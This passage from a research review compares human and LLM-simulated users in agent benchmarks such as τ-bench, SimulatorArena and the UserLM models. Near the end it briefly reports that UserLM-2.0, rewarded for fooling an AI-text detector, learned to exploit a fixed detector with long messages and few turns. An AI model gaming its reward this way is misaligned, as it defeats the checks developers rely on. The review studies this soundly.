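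Giving the simulated user a nationality did not reliably help. When the researchers added a name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya. They re-sorted the tasks into levels each time, so changes of this size could be noise.

### What the two studies agree on

On average, both studies found that agents did better with simulated users than with people, although the difference in the second (50.0% against 45.2%) is small enough to be due to chance. The studies disagree only about the hardest tasks, where part of the second study's result is due to regression to the mean. The 63.6% and 45.2% are not comparable, because the second study used an older agent and the agent had solved a third of its tasks at most once in five simulated runs.

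Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated user to see who was responsible. The customer alone caused 62.2% of the failures when played by a person and 40.0% when simulated. The agent caused 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% with the simulated user. Even the 40.0% is far above the 4% that Yao and colleagues blamed on their simulated user in the airline tasks, perhaps because the two groups assigned blame differently.

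The participants in both studies were playing a role. A participant who forgets the second half of a user instruction makes the agent fail, but someone who really owns a broken keyboard and an unsuitable thermostat is less likely to forget one of them. However, a real customer may be angrier, give up sooner or accept a compromise that the instruction rules out. The human success rates partly measure how well people follow τ-bench's instructions, and could be lower or higher than the rates with real customers.

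### Ranking agents with simulated users

Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as people would, because each study had people talk to only one agent. A simulated user that raised every agent's score by 10 points would still rank the agents correctly. *SimulatorArena* had people talk to nine agents, in mathematics tutoring and document writing.

Dou and colleagues first had GPT-4o play the user given only the task and some background. They then added a profile of a particular participant, with traits such as message length, grammar and how often the person asked for clarification. In tutoring, the simulated user's messages averaged about 90 words without the profile and 24 with it, compared with 16 for people.

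The researchers also tested whether the simulated conversations would lead to the same verdicts on the assistants. They had GPT-4o rate these conversations and compared its ratings with those that people had given after their own. They sorted the ratings into 27 groups per task, by assistant and by difficulty or type of document. They then used Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. The profile raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing, at less than 3% of the cost of hiring people.

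When GPT-4o rated the human conversations themselves, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. A simulated user is unlikely to exceed these correlations with the same judge, so its 0.77 in tutoring is close to the limit. In writing, its correlation is still well below the limit.

The profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulated user was supposed to match. A tutoring profile could include how well the student understood each concept, which may depend on how well the assistant in that conversation had explained it. Such a profile would give the simulated user information about the assistant's quality. The best tutoring profile used only the student's manner of interacting, which limits the problem but does not remove it, since people write differently to a tutor that confuses them. A cleaner test would build a profile from a person's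 conversation with one assistant and use it to predict that person's rating of another.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds.

### Sounding human and getting the score right

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) used Zhou and colleagues' human conversations to build better simulated users. They had a program write and revise personas until the resulting conversations resembled the human ones. In a blind test, readers judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated user.

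They also trained one agent partly on conversations with these users and another only on conversations with the standard simulated user. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent succeeded 36.4% of the time and the second 29.5%. With about 120 chats per agent, a simple comparison cannot rule out that the difference is due to chance.

However, simulated users that sound human do not necessarily give the agent the same success rate as real people do. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several methods with 483 of the same human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. With GPT-5.4 mini playing the customer, the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* were the hardest for an LLM judge to tell from people, but the agent's success rate was 22 points away from the human one. The gap was 9 points for the same model without a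 persona, and also 9 points for Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, which turns a recorded conversation into instructions for the simulated user. They suggest that a persona can make the customer sound more human while also making the task harder or the customer less cooperative than a real one.

### Models trained to talk like users

*Flipping the Dialogue* trained UserLM-8B, a small open model, on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the user's next message from a one-line summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. UserLM-8B was built from a model without assistant training, which worked better than starting from an assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues for the same choice, on the grounds that assistant training removes the ambiguous and uncooperative messages that people write.

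A program that detects AI-written text rated UserLM-8B's opening messages 80% likely to be human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. When an assistant suggested talking about something else, UserLM-8B kept to its original goal 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

UserLM-8B then played the user in mathematics and programming tasks from Laban and colleagues' experiment, in which the user reveals the task in pieces. As the agent, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The paper calls the lower score a more realistic estimate.

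Another explanation for the lower score is that the agent sometimes lacked facts it needed, because UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the information in its instructions, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B also added its own demands in 43.8% of cases, such as that a function should be called "rabbit" or avoid certain built-in commands. Real users do this too, but a benchmark with a fixed answer key may fail an agent that complies. No people did these tasks, so we can't tell whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the score the agent would get with real users.

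UserLM-8B falls below the human baseline on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to follow complicated instructions. The model gave 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per message, nearly twice as many as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

Kantharuban and Mueller found a larger shortfall. With UserLM-8B as the customer, the agent's success rate was 39 points away from the 61% it reached with people, so it must have been about 22%. With a plain Llama model of the same size, it was 21 points off. In Zhou and colleagues' study, UserLM-8B's calibration error of 0.140 means the agent's overall success rate was at most 14 points from the rate with people. Both studies used the same agent model and similar tasks, so much of the difference between their results probably comes from the prompts and software around UserLM-8B.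 Both results are still evidence against treating agents' low scores with UserLM-8B as realistic, at least for tasks with instructions as detailed as τ-bench's.

Two of UserLM-8B's designers have since helped build a successor to address this weakness. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, count a simulated conversation as valid if it meets four conditions:

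- the user does not copy its instructions, repeat itself word for word or start acting as the assistant
- the user ends the conversation
- the user conveys at least 80% of the required information
- at least one of three detectors takes the user for a person

By this measure, 80.2% of real conversations were valid, compared with 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's and 13.0% of UserLM-8B's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which mostly failed to pass as human, reached only 6.7%.

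UserLM-2.0 learned by trial and error, with rewards for conveying the information and for fooling a detector. When the detector stayed the same throughout training, the model soon learned to fool it with long messages and few turns. The designers therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps. This kept the messages varied enough to fool general detectors, but a detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's messages gave them an average probability of being human of only 9.4%, down from 25.3% before the trial-and-error training. Training the model to stay on task therefore still seems to have made its messages somewhat less realistic.

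The new model is also closer to people in how early it reveals information. In their first message, real users conveyed 56% of what they wanted, while two ordinary assistants playing the user conveyed 70 to 77%.

UserLM-2.0 is still weak on detailed requests. When the instructions contained seven pieces of information, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid. Gul and colleagues trained and tested it only on chats without tools or a database, so it may not do better than its predecessor as a customer in τ-bench.
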